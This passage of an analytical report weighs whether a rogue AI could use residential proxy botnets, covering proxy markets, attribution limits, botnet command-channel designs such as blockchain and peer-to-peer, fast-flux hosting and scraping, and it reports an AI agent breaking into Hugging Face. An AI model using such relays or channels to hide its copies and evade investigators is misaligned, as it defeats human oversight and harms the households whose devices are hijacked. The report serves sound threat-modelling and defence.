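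The overlap ranged from 14% to 21% over the period, and Santos's headline figure is 20%. Over the whole 55 days, 8.2 million of the addresses matched, or about 15%, which is the safer figure to quote for the market that Bitsight studied.

Santos calls these figures lower bounds because a sinkhole records only malware that tries to contact a domain under the researchers' control. The count therefore missed infected devices that were switched off or still receiving instructions from working criminal servers. Other errors can inflate the figures. Devices and even whole households can share an address, so the infected machine may not have been the one relaying traffic. Santos also acknowledges that the malware on a device may have nothing to do with its use as a proxy. Because Bitsight picked services with weak customer checks, the result does not describe the whole industry.

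The owners of the other 80% had not necessarily consented, because an SDK hidden in a free game would not have contacted a malware sinkhole.

Santos estimates that close to half of the exit devices of IPIDEA, a Chinese provider with many brands, were infected. The measured overlap was 15% to 26%. The higher estimate rests mainly on the size of the supply. Bitsight saw over 3 million infections a day by the malware that fed IPIDEA, whose exit devices peaked at 2.8 million. These figures show that there were enough infected devices to fill half the pool, but not that they did. The evidence is more direct for Vo1d, a botnet of television boxes. On 25 January, IPIDEA was using 302,238 Vo1d infections as exit devices, 55% of all the Vo1d infections that Bitsight could see worldwide.

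### Prices

Sellers charge either by the gigabyte or by the address, so comparing their prices requires an assumption about how much data each address carries. The table assumes 8 GB per address per month, which is roughly what each home would carry if 100 homes shared the traffic of the web-browsing agent described earlier. SocksEscort's prices come from The Hacker News. TechNadu's *Aisuru and Kimwolf Botnets Operational Mechanics* gives the price charged by Maskify, a provider that Synthient identified as a major seller of Kimwolf's devices. Santos gives the typical price for commercial services.

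| Offer | Date | Listed price | Per address per month | Per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocksEscort, 30 proxies | December 2025 | $15 a month | 50 cents | 6 cents |
| SocksEscort, 5,000 proxies | December 2025 | $200 a month | 4 cents | half a cent |
| Maskify | January 2026 | 30 cents per GB | $2.40 | 30 cents |
| Typical commercial service | early 2026 | $3 per GB | $24 | $3 |

The cheapest offer depends on the job. Opening one 3 MB page costs about a penny at $3 per gigabyte, so logging in to a few accounts would cost almost nothing. The browsing agent, at about 780 GB a month, would cost $2,340 at the typical price and $234 with Maskify. SocksEscort's smallest package offered unlimited bandwidth, so in principle it could have carried all that traffic for $15, with each router handling 26 GB a month.

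Brundage told iTnews that falling prices were largely due to networks that rely on botnets. Maskify's price of 30 cents probably leaves little to pay householders, though it doesn't prove, as TechNadu claims, that the addresses were not ethically sourced. The $250 a month that DSLRoot paid was 500 times what SocksEscort charged for one router in its smaller package. The comparison is loose, because a laptop on a fast line is a better product than a hijacked router, but it gives some idea of how much a seller saves by using devices without their owners' consent.

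Criminals can still make a good living at these prices. Santos puts the revenue of 911 S5 at about $99 million, which is roughly $5 per address over the life of the service, using the FBI's figure of 19 million addresses. The payment platform that SocksEscort's customers used took in more than 5 million euros.

Such low prices suggest that residential addresses aren't scarce, at least for buyers who don't mind where the address is. The prices are easier to reconcile with the premise if control over the devices is scarce. Operators put a lot of effort into getting that control and then spread the cost over many customers.

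### Advertised and observed pools

Proxy services also sell far fewer addresses at any one time than they advertise. Before Google's action took its website offline in January 2026, IPIDEA claimed nearly 900,000 proxies in Australia and almost 150,000 in New Zealand. Brundage told iTnews that Synthient had seen 50,902 IPIDEA addresses in the two countries over seven days, about a twentieth of the advertised number. That week may have fallen after Google's action, which would have lowered IPIDEA's count. But Synthient saw only 190,052 addresses in the two countries from all proxy services combined, less than a fifth of what IPIDEA alone had claimed.

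| Service | Advertised | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| IPIDEA, Australia and New Zealand | about 1,050,000 | 50,902 in a week |
| SocksEscort, worldwide | 35,900 (December 2025) | nearly 8,000 infected routers listed (February 2026) |
| Services in Bitsight's study | often over 50 million | 10,000 to 2.5 million at once |

Worldwide figures for IPIDEA are harder to interpret. The Hacker News (2026) reports that IPIDEA advertised 6.1 million addresses, updated daily. Bitsight saw at most 2.8 million in a day, but tested only five of IPIDEA's brands. Krebs on Security put the daily pool at nearly 10 million devices before Google's action, which would mean IPIDEA had understated its size.

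Much of the disagreement comes from counting addresses instead of devices. A home's IP address changes, so one television box may appear under several addresses in a few weeks. Bitsight counted 53 million addresses in 55 days but never more than 8.4 million in a single day.

Popa was similarly hard to count. Lumen, a company that runs part of the internet's backbone, saw between 1.5 and 2.5 million Popa addresses a day. Nokia monitored 26 of at least 359 servers that passed traffic to Popa's devices and saw 750,000 addresses in a day. Scaling that up to 359 servers would give more than 10 million, but this would be too high if devices connect to several servers. They probably do, because Nokia also estimated that each server had at least 35,000 devices connected at once, which would make 910,000 for the 26 servers, more than the number of addresses it saw.

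Adding up different services' pools is even less reliable, because the same homes appear in several pools. IPinfo, which sells data about internet addresses, found 46% of proxy addresses in more than one pool, and some in as many as 101. Even specialists get the totals wrong. In October 2025 Spur published pool sizes of more than 10 million for both NetNut and Bright Data, a large provider formerly called Luminati. After Bright Data said its figure was greatly overstated, Spur withdrew both numbers, explaining that it had counted addresses routed in bulk through AT&T together with real household devices.

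Home addresses can be cheap worldwide and still hard to find in a particular city. A few million on a given day is plenty for a customer who can use any of them. In Australia and New Zealand, the week's 50,902 addresses averaged about 7,300 new ones a day across both countries, though they did not appear evenly.

### Aisuru's change of business

In 2025, Aisuru's operators began renting their hijacked devices to proxy services. Brundage found one proxy seller whose entire pool matched addresses he had already traced to Aisuru. The operators had full control of the devices and could have used them for whatever paid best, so their choice to sell the connections suggests that a weak device's connection is probably its most valuable part.

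The operators might have preferred relaying even at a lower profit, because it draws much less attention than flooding. Aisuru's flooding attacks sent so much traffic out of infected homes that they disrupted service for the neighbours and damaged internet providers' equipment, and large providers responded by sharing lists of the servers that controlled the botnet. Still, the operators don't seem to have given up flooding. ThaiCERT reports that Kimwolf, which QiAnXin XLab linked to the same operators, was still issuing attack commands in enormous numbers in late November 2025, a month after Krebs on Security described the new business.

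A bigger difficulty is that nobody was offering to rent television boxes or routers for AI computing. Aisuru's operators chose between the markets that existed, so their choice shows that relaying traffic was more attractive than flooding targets with it. It isn't evidence of how relaying would compare with running AI models if someone found a good way to do that on such devices.

XCPE is a somewhat better test, because Videostrong's customers could load any software onto the boxes. The customers used the boxes to run proxies, generate fraudulent advertising views, steal account details and spread more malware. None of the published accounts mentions AI computing. This fits the calculations in the previous section, although it could also mean that no one had yet written suitable software.

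Demand for home addresses also depends on what buyers believe the addresses will do. Cloudflare told iTnews that it can use many other signs to tell automated traffic from human traffic, whatever address it comes from. Cloudflare sells that service, so it has reason to make proxies sound like a waste of money. But if its claim is even partly right, some buyers get less protection than they think.

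All of these customers are people or companies, and a rogue AI might want other things. The closest evidence comes from AI agents that work for human customers. Source, the company that Oxylabs became part of in October 2026, told Amir that such agents had quadrupled demand for its services, and investors valued it at a reported $3.6 billion. Synthient is sceptical of such claims. It accepts that AI brings in a lot of money but says that most of the proxy traffic it sees is still fraud and other abuse, and that providers talk about AI partly to improve their image. Include Security gives a reason to expect at least some demand from agents: many websites slow down or block requests from data centres, where most agents run. A rogue AI running in a data centre would face the same restrictions.

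## What a relay hides and what it leaves visible

Customers of proxy services pay to route their traffic through somebody else's home internet connection. Premise 3 is that this hides the traffic's origin well enough to matter, which depends on who is looking. A website often has little more than an IP address and a few seconds to judge it, while an investigator may have months and the power to demand records from proxy companies, payment services and network operators.

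### Anonymity and cover

According to Lumen, residential proxies give attackers anonymity and cover. A relay often provides both, but it can provide one without the other.

A card fraud case that Lumen investigated illustrates cover without anonymity. Lumen's researchers found a server holding more than 2,000 rows of fresh credit card data and the cardholders' personal details. The fraudster, who operated from Vietnam, also kept files there on several residential proxy services. Most of the cards were American, and the files showed a preference for exit devices in the cardholder's own state. A purchase with a Texan's card would seem to come from Texas, as a shop or card company would expect. But the fraudster had left the whole server open to anyone who visited its address, and Lumen read the files and alerted banks and the police. The relays could not protect against this mistake because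 they disguised only the traffic that went through them.

The flood of page requests that led Qurium to Popa is an example of anonymity without cover. The requests came from home addresses, but Qurium still noticed them because automated requests on that scale do not look like people reading websites. The addresses did obscure who was responsible, because knowing which network carried the requests does not reveal which customer ordered them.

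A rogue AI might want cover or anonymity, depending on the task. It would want cover to open an account with a cloud company, which might refuse a customer who looked suspicious. If it were attacking a company openly, cover would be of little use, but it might still want to stay anonymous until it finished.

### Five questions about one attack

Attribution can mean answering any of several questions, and answering one may not settle the others. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) separates three for cyber operations that AI systems initiate: which state's system acted, who deployed it, and who commanded the deployment. When traffic is relayed, there are also questions about the relay itself.

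| Question | Effect of a home relay | Where investigators can look |
|---|---|---|
| Which device sent the traffic to the target? | The target sees the exit device's address | The internet provider's records and the device itself |
| Which proxy network carried it? | Resale between networks can confuse the answer | Software on the device and the servers it contacts |
| Which customer paid for it? | The target never sees the customer's address | The proxy provider's records, payments and network operators' data |
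| Which organisation directed it? | Investigators lose one way of linking attacks | Tools, habits, targets and mistakes |
| Was the actor a person or an AI? | Almost none | The pattern of the work and the logs of AI companies |

A relay does not hide the exit device, and it makes the device's owner more conspicuous because a stranger's traffic now carries the household's IP address. Tracing an address to the device can still be difficult. Lumen gives the example of a phone running proxy software whose owner connects to a coffee shop's Wi-Fi. The traffic then comes from the shop's address, and the phone has probably left by the time anyone asks about it.

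Investigators can sometimes identify the proxy network from the software on a device. *Static Attribution of Android Residential Proxy Malware Using Graph Kernels* (2026) attempts this by comparing the code of Android proxy programs and sorting them into families. But Lumen warns that proxy companies resell one another's devices and that many devices carry several networks' software at once. Even with the device in hand, it can be hard to tell which network was responsible for a particular request.

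Home relays help most in hiding which customer paid, because the exit device receives traffic only from the provider's servers. IPIDEA had two layers of servers, according to The Hacker News. An enrolled device first contacted a server that gave it a list of other servers, then regularly asked one of those for traffic to relay. Google counted about 7,400 servers in this second layer. An investigator examining such a device might find the addresses of IPIDEA's servers and of the websites the device had visited, but would not find the customer's address, because the customer had connected only to IPIDEA.

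Relays have a less direct effect on identifying who directed an attack. If a group rents its own server and uses it for five attacks, investigators who recognise the server can link all five. They lose that link if the group instead uses home internet addresses shared with thousands of other customers. But a relay doesn't change what its customer writes or does, so investigators who study the attacker's behaviour have nearly as much evidence as they would without the relay.

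### Why a shared address does not identify an attacker

When attackers share home IP addresses, the addresses alone don't show whether two attacks came from the same person, because several people may use one address and one person may use a thousand. Suppose an exit device relays traffic for 50 customers in a day, and a website records only the address and date of a visit. The visit could have come from any of the 50 customers or anyone in the household. An exact time would narrow the choice, but only for someone who also had the proxy provider's logs.

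When internet providers share an address among households, it can have hundreds or thousands of customers behind it. *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (2026) found that under IPv4, the older of the internet's two addressing systems, less than 2% of active addresses carry over 40% of the traffic. Traffic from addresses shared on this scale is increasing. Such sharing is much rarer under IPv6, the newer system, so an address there might identify a household more reliably, but it still would not identify the proxy customer.

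*The Invisible Army*, published by the security company GreyNoise in April 2026, shows how widely hostile traffic from homes is spread. GreyNoise, which records attacks with sensors across the internet, analysed 4 billion malicious connections to those sensors from the 90 days up to 27 February 2026. Residential addresses made up 39% of the addresses and were the source of 22% of the connections. They belonged to 683 internet providers, none of which accounted for more than 8% of the total, according to Help Net Security's *Residential proxies make a mockery of IP-based defenses*. Blocking the worst provider entirely would therefore stop at most 8% of this traffic and would shut out all of that provider's innocent customers.

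Blocking individual addresses isn't much better. GreyNoise saw 78% of the residential addresses in only one or two sessions, so a block usually comes too late to stop the attacker and affects the household instead. If the internet provider has put hundreds of homes behind that address, they all lose access and have no obvious way to find out why.

The study is weaker evidence about relays than these figures suggest. GreyNoise counted several kinds of hostile traffic from homes, including worms that spread from infected Windows computers without a relay. It also checked addresses it had classified as residential against data from Censys, a company that scans the internet to see what is connected to it, and could confirm only 42% of them. Including hijacked equipment such as home routers raised this to 62%. The other 38% were servers or scanners mislabelled as residential. If the same proportions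 hold for the whole dataset, home connections made up about a quarter of the hostile addresses instead of 39%.

Attackers also seem to use home addresses mainly for reconnaissance. Only 0.1% of the residential sessions carried code meant to exploit a weakness, compared with 1.0% of the sessions from hosting companies. Help Net Security describes attackers mapping their targets from home addresses and then continuing from data centres. In such a case, the relay hides the reconnaissance, but the attack itself comes from a server whose hosting company may have a record of the customer.

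### Criminals and governments on the same relays

The best evidence that experienced attackers find home relays useful comes from IPIDEA. In one week of January 2026, Google saw more than 550 of the threat groups it tracks using addresses it had identified as IPIDEA exit devices, according to Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups*. A threat group is a security company's label for a series of intrusions that seem to be by the same people. The groups Google saw included some from China, North Korea, Iran and Russia, and their aims ranged from ordinary crime to espionage. They got into victims' online software and internal networks, and tried common passwords on many accounts. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence team, told The Hacker News that home connections let attackers "hide in plain sight".

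The figure counts groups that used certain addresses, not IPIDEA's customers, and some of the groups may have come through other services that resold the same devices. Google could hardly have told hundreds of groups apart by addresses that they shared, so it must have recognised them by other signs, such as their tools or targets. The relays therefore hid where these groups were connecting from, but not which groups they were. The count leaves out any group that Google failed to recognise, so it can't be used to estimate how often the disguise works completely.

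Some relay networks serve governments in particular. Bloomberg Law's report on the April 2026 advisory about Chinese state-backed groups gives the example of Raptor Train, which the FBI found had infected more than 200,000 devices worldwide. BeInCrypto's *15 Cyber Agencies Issue Joint Warning on China-Linked Covert Botnet Threat* reports that a Chinese company, Integrity Technology Group, ran it. China-linked groups used to obtain their infrastructure individually, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), but most are now believed to use networks of hijacked devices, according to New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre.

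These groups are a good test of premise 3 because a government can afford any server it wants, so hijacked routers must offer something that rented servers do not. They are attractive partly because they are cheap, but the NSA (2026), the American signals intelligence agency, says that the networks also disguise where attacks come from and who is responsible. Even so, investigators identified Raptor Train, along with the company running it and the country behind it. A large relay network may be harder to hide than each operation that uses it, since thousands of infected routers all have to contact somebody's servers.

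### What investigators can still use

Investigators can already trace individual attacks by combining platform records, infrastructure logs, financial trails and legal orders, according to *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026). The work is slow because each incident needs its own inquiry across several organisations. Chocron and colleagues expect AI agents to cause incidents faster than investigators can follow them up, so even an attacker who left plenty of evidence might benefit from the backlog.

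Investigators can start with the proxy provider, since its gateway receives the customer's address, but its records may not be much use. Lumen describes one small service that required no registration and told customers it did not monitor them. Foreign courts may also have difficulty getting the records, because about half of the malicious proxy botnets that Lumen tracks have Chinese operators.

Investigators can trace a customer through payments even if the proxy seller has kept no logs. A payment platform like the one SocksEscort's customers used may hold more information about its users than the seller does, and one payment account may link purchases from several sellers. Cryptocurrency makes it harder to identify who made a payment, although most kinds leave a public transaction record. If the customer were a rogue AI, the payments might lead to a stolen account instead of a person, but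 investigators could still ask the payment company to freeze the money.

The customer's software also tends to behave the same way whichever address it uses. Small details of how a program opens a connection can form a fingerprint, and GreyNoise recommends these fingerprints over address lists because they stay the same when the address changes. Using fingerprints associated with IPIDEA, GreyNoise measured a 46% fall in residential sessions between December 2025 and February 2026, a period in which Google acted against the network. A fingerprint can show that two sessions probably came from the same software, but it doesn't identify who was running it.

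Other methods try to recognise the relaying itself. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier that judges from the first five packets of a connection, the small units in which data travels, whether a residential proxy is relaying it. The classifier found 93% of the relayed connections, and 93% of the connections it flagged were relayed. A smaller share of its flags would probably be correct on an ordinary network, where relayed traffic is rarer. If half of the test connections were relayed, the classifier wrongly flagged about 7% of the ordinary ones. At that rate, on a network where one connection in a hundred is relayed, only about one flag in nine would be correct. Even a perfect classifier would show only that somebody was using the household as a relay, without identifying them.

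A company that carries traffic between other networks can sometimes see both ends of a relay. By comparing the timing and amount of data at each end, it may be able to link a customer to a household without reading the contents. The match may be uncertain, because the company sees only the traffic that crosses its own network and a busy gateway handles many customers at once. Lumen has used its view of backbone traffic mainly to study whole proxy networks. It counted more than 1,000 servers in NetNut's system, including about 400 customer gateways. It has also looked at these networks' customers, and often sees heavy activity from addresses in China.

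Operators' carelessness also helps investigators. Lumen found another directory that anyone could open, like the card fraudster's, on an address it attributes to NetNut. Files in it suggested that the operators used AI models to write software and help manage their systems.

All of these methods take time. A relay that protects a criminal for a few weeks may only postpone an arrest, but a rogue AI might gain more from the same delay because it could use the time to copy itself elsewhere or finish what it was doing. Premise 3 is therefore easier to defend as a claim about delay than about permanent anonymity.

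### Telling an AI from a person

With a rogue AI, investigators would also have to establish that nobody was directing it. In *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, the legal test for technical attribution is whether a system under a state's effective control carried out the operation. A rogue AI is by definition under nobody's control, so the correct answer might be that no state was responsible. It would be hard to prove that nobody was in control, because investigators who trace a relayed attack and find no person behind it may have missed someone the relays hid.

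In *Signals in the Noise* (2026), Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues asked three experts how to tell an autonomous AI from a person using AI. The experts saw almost no difference in single actions, such as the response to a firewall, and they distrusted timing because an AI could keep to human working hours. They trusted the results of the work more. One expert said that people usually do the minimum, whereas an AI might disguise an entire program when a person would have changed one function and a few names. An AI might also use methods as sophisticated as a government's against a trivial target. Relaying the traffic through a home device would not hide either of these signs.

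One expert suggested that a rogue AI could carry out a whole attack alone, without buying stolen passwords or tools from other criminals. It would then leave no traces of such purchases on criminal markets. Renting home relays would leave such a trace. If the AI built its own botnet instead, it would avoid the purchase but leave other evidence on every device it infected.

These are opinions, and the paper, published in June 2026, had no confirmed attack by a rogue AI to test them against. Data from other attacks is also lacking, because defenders do not usually record whether AI was involved. The distinction itself may sometimes be unclear, for instance when a person gives an AI a broad task and the AI carries it out by methods nobody authorised. Behaviour is also becoming easier to fake. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) had AI agents imitate five known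 hacking groups, and they argue that this undermines attribution based on attackers' habits.

If the AI uses a model on a company's servers, the company's logs may show who was behind an attack. Chocron and colleagues point out that the victim sees the attack and the AI company sees the account behind it, but neither sees both. This happened in 2026 when an AI agent from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face was reconstructing the attack while OpenAI was looking into unusual activity in one of its own tests, and the source became clear only when the two investigations connected.

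Chocron and colleagues propose a way to connect them sooner. An authorised investigator puts distinctive text where the agent is likely to read it, and the AI company searches its logs from around that time for the text. Home relays should not affect this method, since they pass the text along unchanged. But the method only works if an AI company has logs to search. Chocron and colleagues exclude agents whose models run entirely on their operators' own machines, and the method would also fail against a rogue AI that had copied itself to hardware outside its developer's control.

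### The consequences of blaming the wrong attacker

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise that gives some idea of what a mistaken attribution could lead to. RAND ran it four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with different participants each time. The 50 participants in total played the President's most senior national security advisers. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Each two-hour session had two parts.

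In the first part, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. Participants said that if China had done it, the attack would be an act of war, and the United States would have to head off further Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, participants might want a broad international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to cooperate with China at once to lock down networks before the AI spread. They considered these responses incompatible because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

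The second part was set a week later. The organisers told participants that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, and had since spread through systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then. The week's delay was scripted, so it is not an estimate of how long attribution would take.

RAND did not study proxies, so any connection between its exercise and home relays is an inference. Relays could prolong the time in which advisers have to make decisions without knowing who attacked them. They might also direct suspicion at the wrong country. Security agencies now associate networks of hijacked routers with China, so an attack through such a network might look Chinese even if a rogue AI was behind it. An experienced analyst would know that criminals and several governments use home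 relays, and would treat them as weak evidence of who was responsible. But political leaders might not wait for that analysis after a deadly attack.

The exercise also suggests that disguise might matter less, because participants identified measures they would take whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that attackers might have compromised. A rogue AI gains less by hiding when a government can do more before it knows who attacked it. For the decisions that did depend on the attacker's identity, participants wanted a reliable way to trace an AI agent to its origin or owner, and to tell whether an attack was intentional or an accident. They also wanted a private channel to China that both governments had set up before any crisis. Smith and colleagues note that the government could not see much of an AI's behaviour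 directly and would need information from the companies that own or run the affected networks. If the attack had come through home relays, the government would also need the proxy providers' records, some of which would be in China.

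## Command channels, hosting and mass web collection

Premise 4 is that a rogue AI would need what relays provide, but this depends on what it was trying to do. Criminals and companies already use household devices to pass instructions to scattered machines, keep servers reachable and collect web pages in bulk. A rogue AI might not need to do all of these things.

### Why scattered programs need instructions

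A program on a hijacked television box can do only what its author built it to do. Its controller needs a command channel to make it contact a new target, install an update or stop, and the program has to send back any results.

A home relay needs a command channel more than most software does, because it is idle until a customer's request arrives. In the services that Huang and colleagues studied, the exit device therefore stayed connected to the gateway all the time.

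Copies of a capable AI model depend less on instructions. A copy could work for a long time without them because it can choose its own next step. It might still contact the other copies to avoid repeating work or to share money and stolen passwords, and AI agents did build their own channels in July 2026 (see "What AI agents have done with other people's machines"). But a rogue AI that hijacked home devices to use as relays would have to keep all of them under control, so it would have a larger command problem than it had without them.

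### Three designs for a command channel

In the simplest design, every device contacts a server that the controller runs. The software on the device usually stores a domain name instead of a numerical address, so the controller can move to a new server and point the name at it. Popa, the botnet that security firms linked to the proxy service NetNut, uses this design on a large scale. Lumen told Krebs on Security that 250 to 300 internet addresses directed Popa's devices, and Qurium found about 46 controller domains and more than 300 backend servers.

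Defenders can stop a botnet like this without visiting people's homes if they take away enough of its domain names and servers at once. Popa's operators lost most of their domains in July 2025 but recovered by registering new ones. In July 2026, the FBI and IRS criminal investigators went further and seized hundreds of domains, Krebs on Security reported. Google said the operation had cut the number of usable devices by millions, according to The Hacker News' *Residential Proxy*.

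Stopping a proxy network may require action against its servers as well as its domain names. iTnews' *Google busts giant IPIDEA residential proxy network* (2026) reported that IPIDEA lost millions of devices when its control domains were removed that January. Two of its linked brands, 922proxy and PyProxy, lost more than 99.8% of their active addresses almost immediately. But iTnews later reported that the servers behind them were still running and that the network had resumed collecting data by connecting directly to the servers' numerical addresses.

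In a peer-to-peer design, the devices pass instructions to one another. Each knows the addresses of some of the others, so a new instruction can start at any device and spread through the network. Mozi, which infected routers and video recorders, worked this way. It had no central server that defenders could remove to stop it, and if they had cleaned a thousand devices, the rest would still have been in touch. Defenders also could not send a fake shutdown order, because Mozi's devices checked each instruction for the controller's digital signature. The botnet collapsed in August 2023, when somebody with the right key sent an update that shut it down. The security company ESET, which analysed the update, suspected that Mozi's creators had sent it, possibly under pressure from the Chinese police.

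In the third design, the controller leaves instructions in a public place online, and the devices check there for them. If an ordinary company runs the place, it can close the controller's account. Google Threat Intelligence Group did this in July 2026, when it disabled Google accounts and services that NetNut had been using for its command channel. NetNut's network combined the first and third designs, so defenders had to act against both.

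A blockchain is harder to deal with because it is a public record that many independent computers copy, and no company can delete an entry from it. The operators of the Aeternum botnet store encrypted instructions on a blockchain called Polygon. Qrator Labs, a security company, told The Hacker News that this makes the command system "effectively permanent". That is truer of the record than of the botnet, because an infected device still has to reach a computer that holds a copy of the blockchain. A network operator could block this, but people who use Polygon for ordinary purposes would lose access too.

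| Design | Botnet | What a defender must remove |
|---|---|---|
| Central servers | Popa | The domain names and the servers, all at about the same time |
| Peer-to-peer | Mozi | The devices one by one, unless someone obtains the controller's key |
| Instructions on a blockchain | Aeternum | The infections, or the devices' access to the blockchain |

The designs that best resist removal are of limited use to a relay network. An order such as "attack this website" takes up a few dozen characters and can sit on a blockchain until a device reads it. A relay has to carry whole web pages back to a customer within seconds, so it needs a fast connection to a gateway. Nokia estimated that each of Popa's relay servers handled tens of thousands of devices at once. A blockchain could still help the devices find a new gateway after defenders had removed the old one. Glupteba, a botnet that Google acted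 against in 2021, used the Bitcoin blockchain as a backup way to tell its devices the current server's address. The controller could then recover from a takedown, but would need new servers each time.

A controller can also hide a command server behind other people's relays. According to iTnews, criminals used IPIDEA's network in the command systems of BadBox 2.0 and Aisuru. A defender who traces an infected machine's traffic then finds a household instead of the command server.

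The value of this to a rogue AI depends on what it is commanding. Messages between copies of a model would be short and could travel through any email or document service where the copies had accounts. Each login would reveal the copy's location to the service, so a copy on a stolen server might use a home relay to hide it, but one relay per copy would be plenty. A botnet of household devices would need far more infrastructure, most of it just to run the botnet.

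### Hosting on household devices

Hosting means keeping a website, file or service on a machine that others can reach at any time. A rogue AI might want to host a page that takes payments, a store of files for its copies, or the central server for a command channel.

Most household devices are poor hosts because nobody outside the home can start a connection to them. A home's devices share one public address, so the router records which device asked for a web page and sends the reply there. When an outside computer makes first contact, the router has no such record and normally discards the message. If the internet provider also puts many households behind one address, the provider's equipment has no record of where to send the message either. A relay avoids the problem because the exit device starts the connection to the gateway.

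Home IP addresses also change. Huang and colleagues compared their 2.1 million relay addresses with those from three earlier studies, and only 12% appeared in any of the older lists. The studies covered different proxy services, which may account for much of the low overlap, but Huang and colleagues also attribute it to devices that move and providers that reassign addresses. Someone returning to a website at last month's address might reach another household's router. Even if the address hasn't changed, the owner may have switched the device off.

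Slow uploads are another drawback. A home connection that uploads at 5 megabits a second takes about five seconds to send a 3 MB page. If ten people opened the page at once, each would wait nearly fifty seconds.

Routers do better than televisions because they hold the home's public address, so outsiders can reach them directly unless the provider shares that address among customers. They also stay on day and night, because the whole household loses its connection when they go off. Figures for Ngioweb, a botnet made up mainly of home and small-office routers and smart devices, give some idea of how long such devices last. The Hacker News reports that in 2024 Lumen saw about 35,000 working devices on an average day, and 40% of them stayed active for a month or longer.

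A host with a 60% chance of disappearing within a month is too unreliable to use alone, but a group of them is much more dependable. If ten routers each had that chance, independently of one another, the chance of losing all ten within a month would be about 0.6%. The risks would not be independent, however, if defenders found the software that all ten were running.

A group of hijacked routers can also hide a more capable server. The controller keeps a website on the hidden server and points the site's domain name at a few of the routers. A visitor connects to one of them, which fetches the page from the server and passes it on. Every few minutes the controller points the name at other routers, a practice known as fast flux. An investigator who looks up the name finds the address of a household router, and blocking that address does little because later visitors are sent to other routers.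 The domain name has to stay the same for visitors to find the site, so the company that registered the name can still take it offline. An investigator with access to one of the routers may also be able to see which server it fetches pages from.

Popa's operators had well over a million home addresses available each day, yet Qurium found their backend servers at hosting companies in several countries. The operators could have tried to run these servers from homes, but evidently preferred machines that stay online and can serve tens of thousands of devices. Recordings of the traffic leaving Popa's devices would not show whether customers also used the devices as fronts for websites, so those recordings are not evidence that the practice is rare.

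A rogue AI would probably share this need only after other arrangements had failed. It could put a page or a file on an ordinary hosting service and move it elsewhere when the company closed the account. Home routers would become more attractive if hosting companies kept finding its accounts within hours. They would suit small pages and short messages better than copies of the model, which would take hours to transfer over a home connection.

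### How websites limit automated visitors

Websites have several defences against scraping, the automated collection of their pages. Rate limits cap the number of requests each IP address can make in a given time. Regional limits block visitors from outside a country or group of countries. With bot blocking, a site tries to detect automated visitors and turn them away, often starting with any that come from a data centre.

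Home relays work best against rate limits. If a website has a million pages and allows each address 100 pages an hour, someone who wants every page can spread the requests over enough homes to keep each one under the limit.

| Homes | Pages fetched through each | Shortest time within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 417 days |
| 100 | 10,000 | 4 days |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 hours |
| 100,000 | 10 | less than an hour |

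With the collection spread across 100,000 homes, no address comes near the limit, and the website's server is more likely than the limit to slow the collection. The website could allow fewer pages per address, but that would also affect real readers, who each use a single address and sometimes share it.

The flood of page requests that led Qurium to Popa in May 2026 hit the website of Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism, a non-profit organisation in Jordan. According to Qurium's *Opaque Scrapers Hiding in the Crowd*, the site received 3,593,003 requests from 1,340,761 addresses in just over 23 hours, or about 2.7 from each. If they had all come from one address, it would have made about 155,000 requests an hour, and a rate limit would have stopped it. To have much effect on the actual traffic, a limit would have had to allow fewer than three requests a day from each address, which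 would also have blocked readers from opening a third article.

Three-quarters of the addresses appeared in only one session, and the rest typically took more than two hours to return. The addresses belonged to more than 7,300 networks in 223 countries and territories. Blocking single addresses or whole networks therefore had the same drawbacks as it did against the hostile traffic that GreyNoise recorded. Qurium estimates that scrapers and other automated visitors cause at least a quarter of the traffic and processing costs of the organisations it hosts.

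Qurium recorded the part of the traffic that came from one large Vietnamese provider and found that more than 97% of it had the same connection fingerprint. A filter for this fingerprint could have caught requests that a count per address missed, although it might also have caught ordinary visitors with similar equipment.

Qurium was at first wrong about how the scraper worked. It suspected that NetNut was borrowing addresses inside internet providers' networks, without any software in people's homes, and built a small laboratory version to show that this was possible. Less than a month later, it traced the traffic to Popa's software on consumer devices. The pattern of addresses fitted both explanations, so a website's records alone were not enough to tell which was right.

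Getting past a website's regional limits requires a relay in the right place, but one may be enough. Huang and colleagues saw customers reach nine military websites that restricted access by location, seven American and two Chinese, using only relays in the same country as each site. One of the Chinese sites handled weapons purchasing and could not be opened from abroad. The researchers also confirmed suspicious traffic to 73 sensitive systems in China, including airport and industrial controls, all through relays inside China. They could not tell who was behind these visits. Visits to government, military and educational websites were a small but possibly serious part of the business, making up only about 21,000 of the 116 million connections the researchers recorded.

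A home IP address does not defeat every form of bot blocking. A website that requires visitors to log in can count requests per account instead of per address, so the collector needs more accounts as well as more homes. The relay's own network can also block requests. Sundvall and Brunsdon (2026), of the security company Infoblox, point out that when an exit device is inside a company, the company's filters also apply to the relayed traffic and may block its destination.

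### What customers send through home relays

People were using home relays for large-scale automated web visits before AI developers' demand for training data could have been the main reason. In a study published in 2024, Huang and colleagues recorded relay traffic from 3 June to 31 December 2022, mostly before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. About 95% of the connections went to websites. Among the thousand most visited sites, shopping was the largest category, with 29% of web connections. On one day, a single relay carried 78,405 connections to a login system of the American telephone company AT&T, far more than any household could account for.

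Email made up about 3% of the connections, and nearly all of it was spam, addressed to 2.3 million recipients. Mail servers cut off about three-quarters of the attempts before the sender could name a recipient, and rejected most of the messages that got further. About one attempt in 18 delivered a message. When the servers gave a reason for rejecting a message, it was the content about 70% of the time and a blocklisted address 30% of the time. Using a home IP address got these senders past some checks, but many of the addresses already had a bad record and most of the messages still looked like spam.

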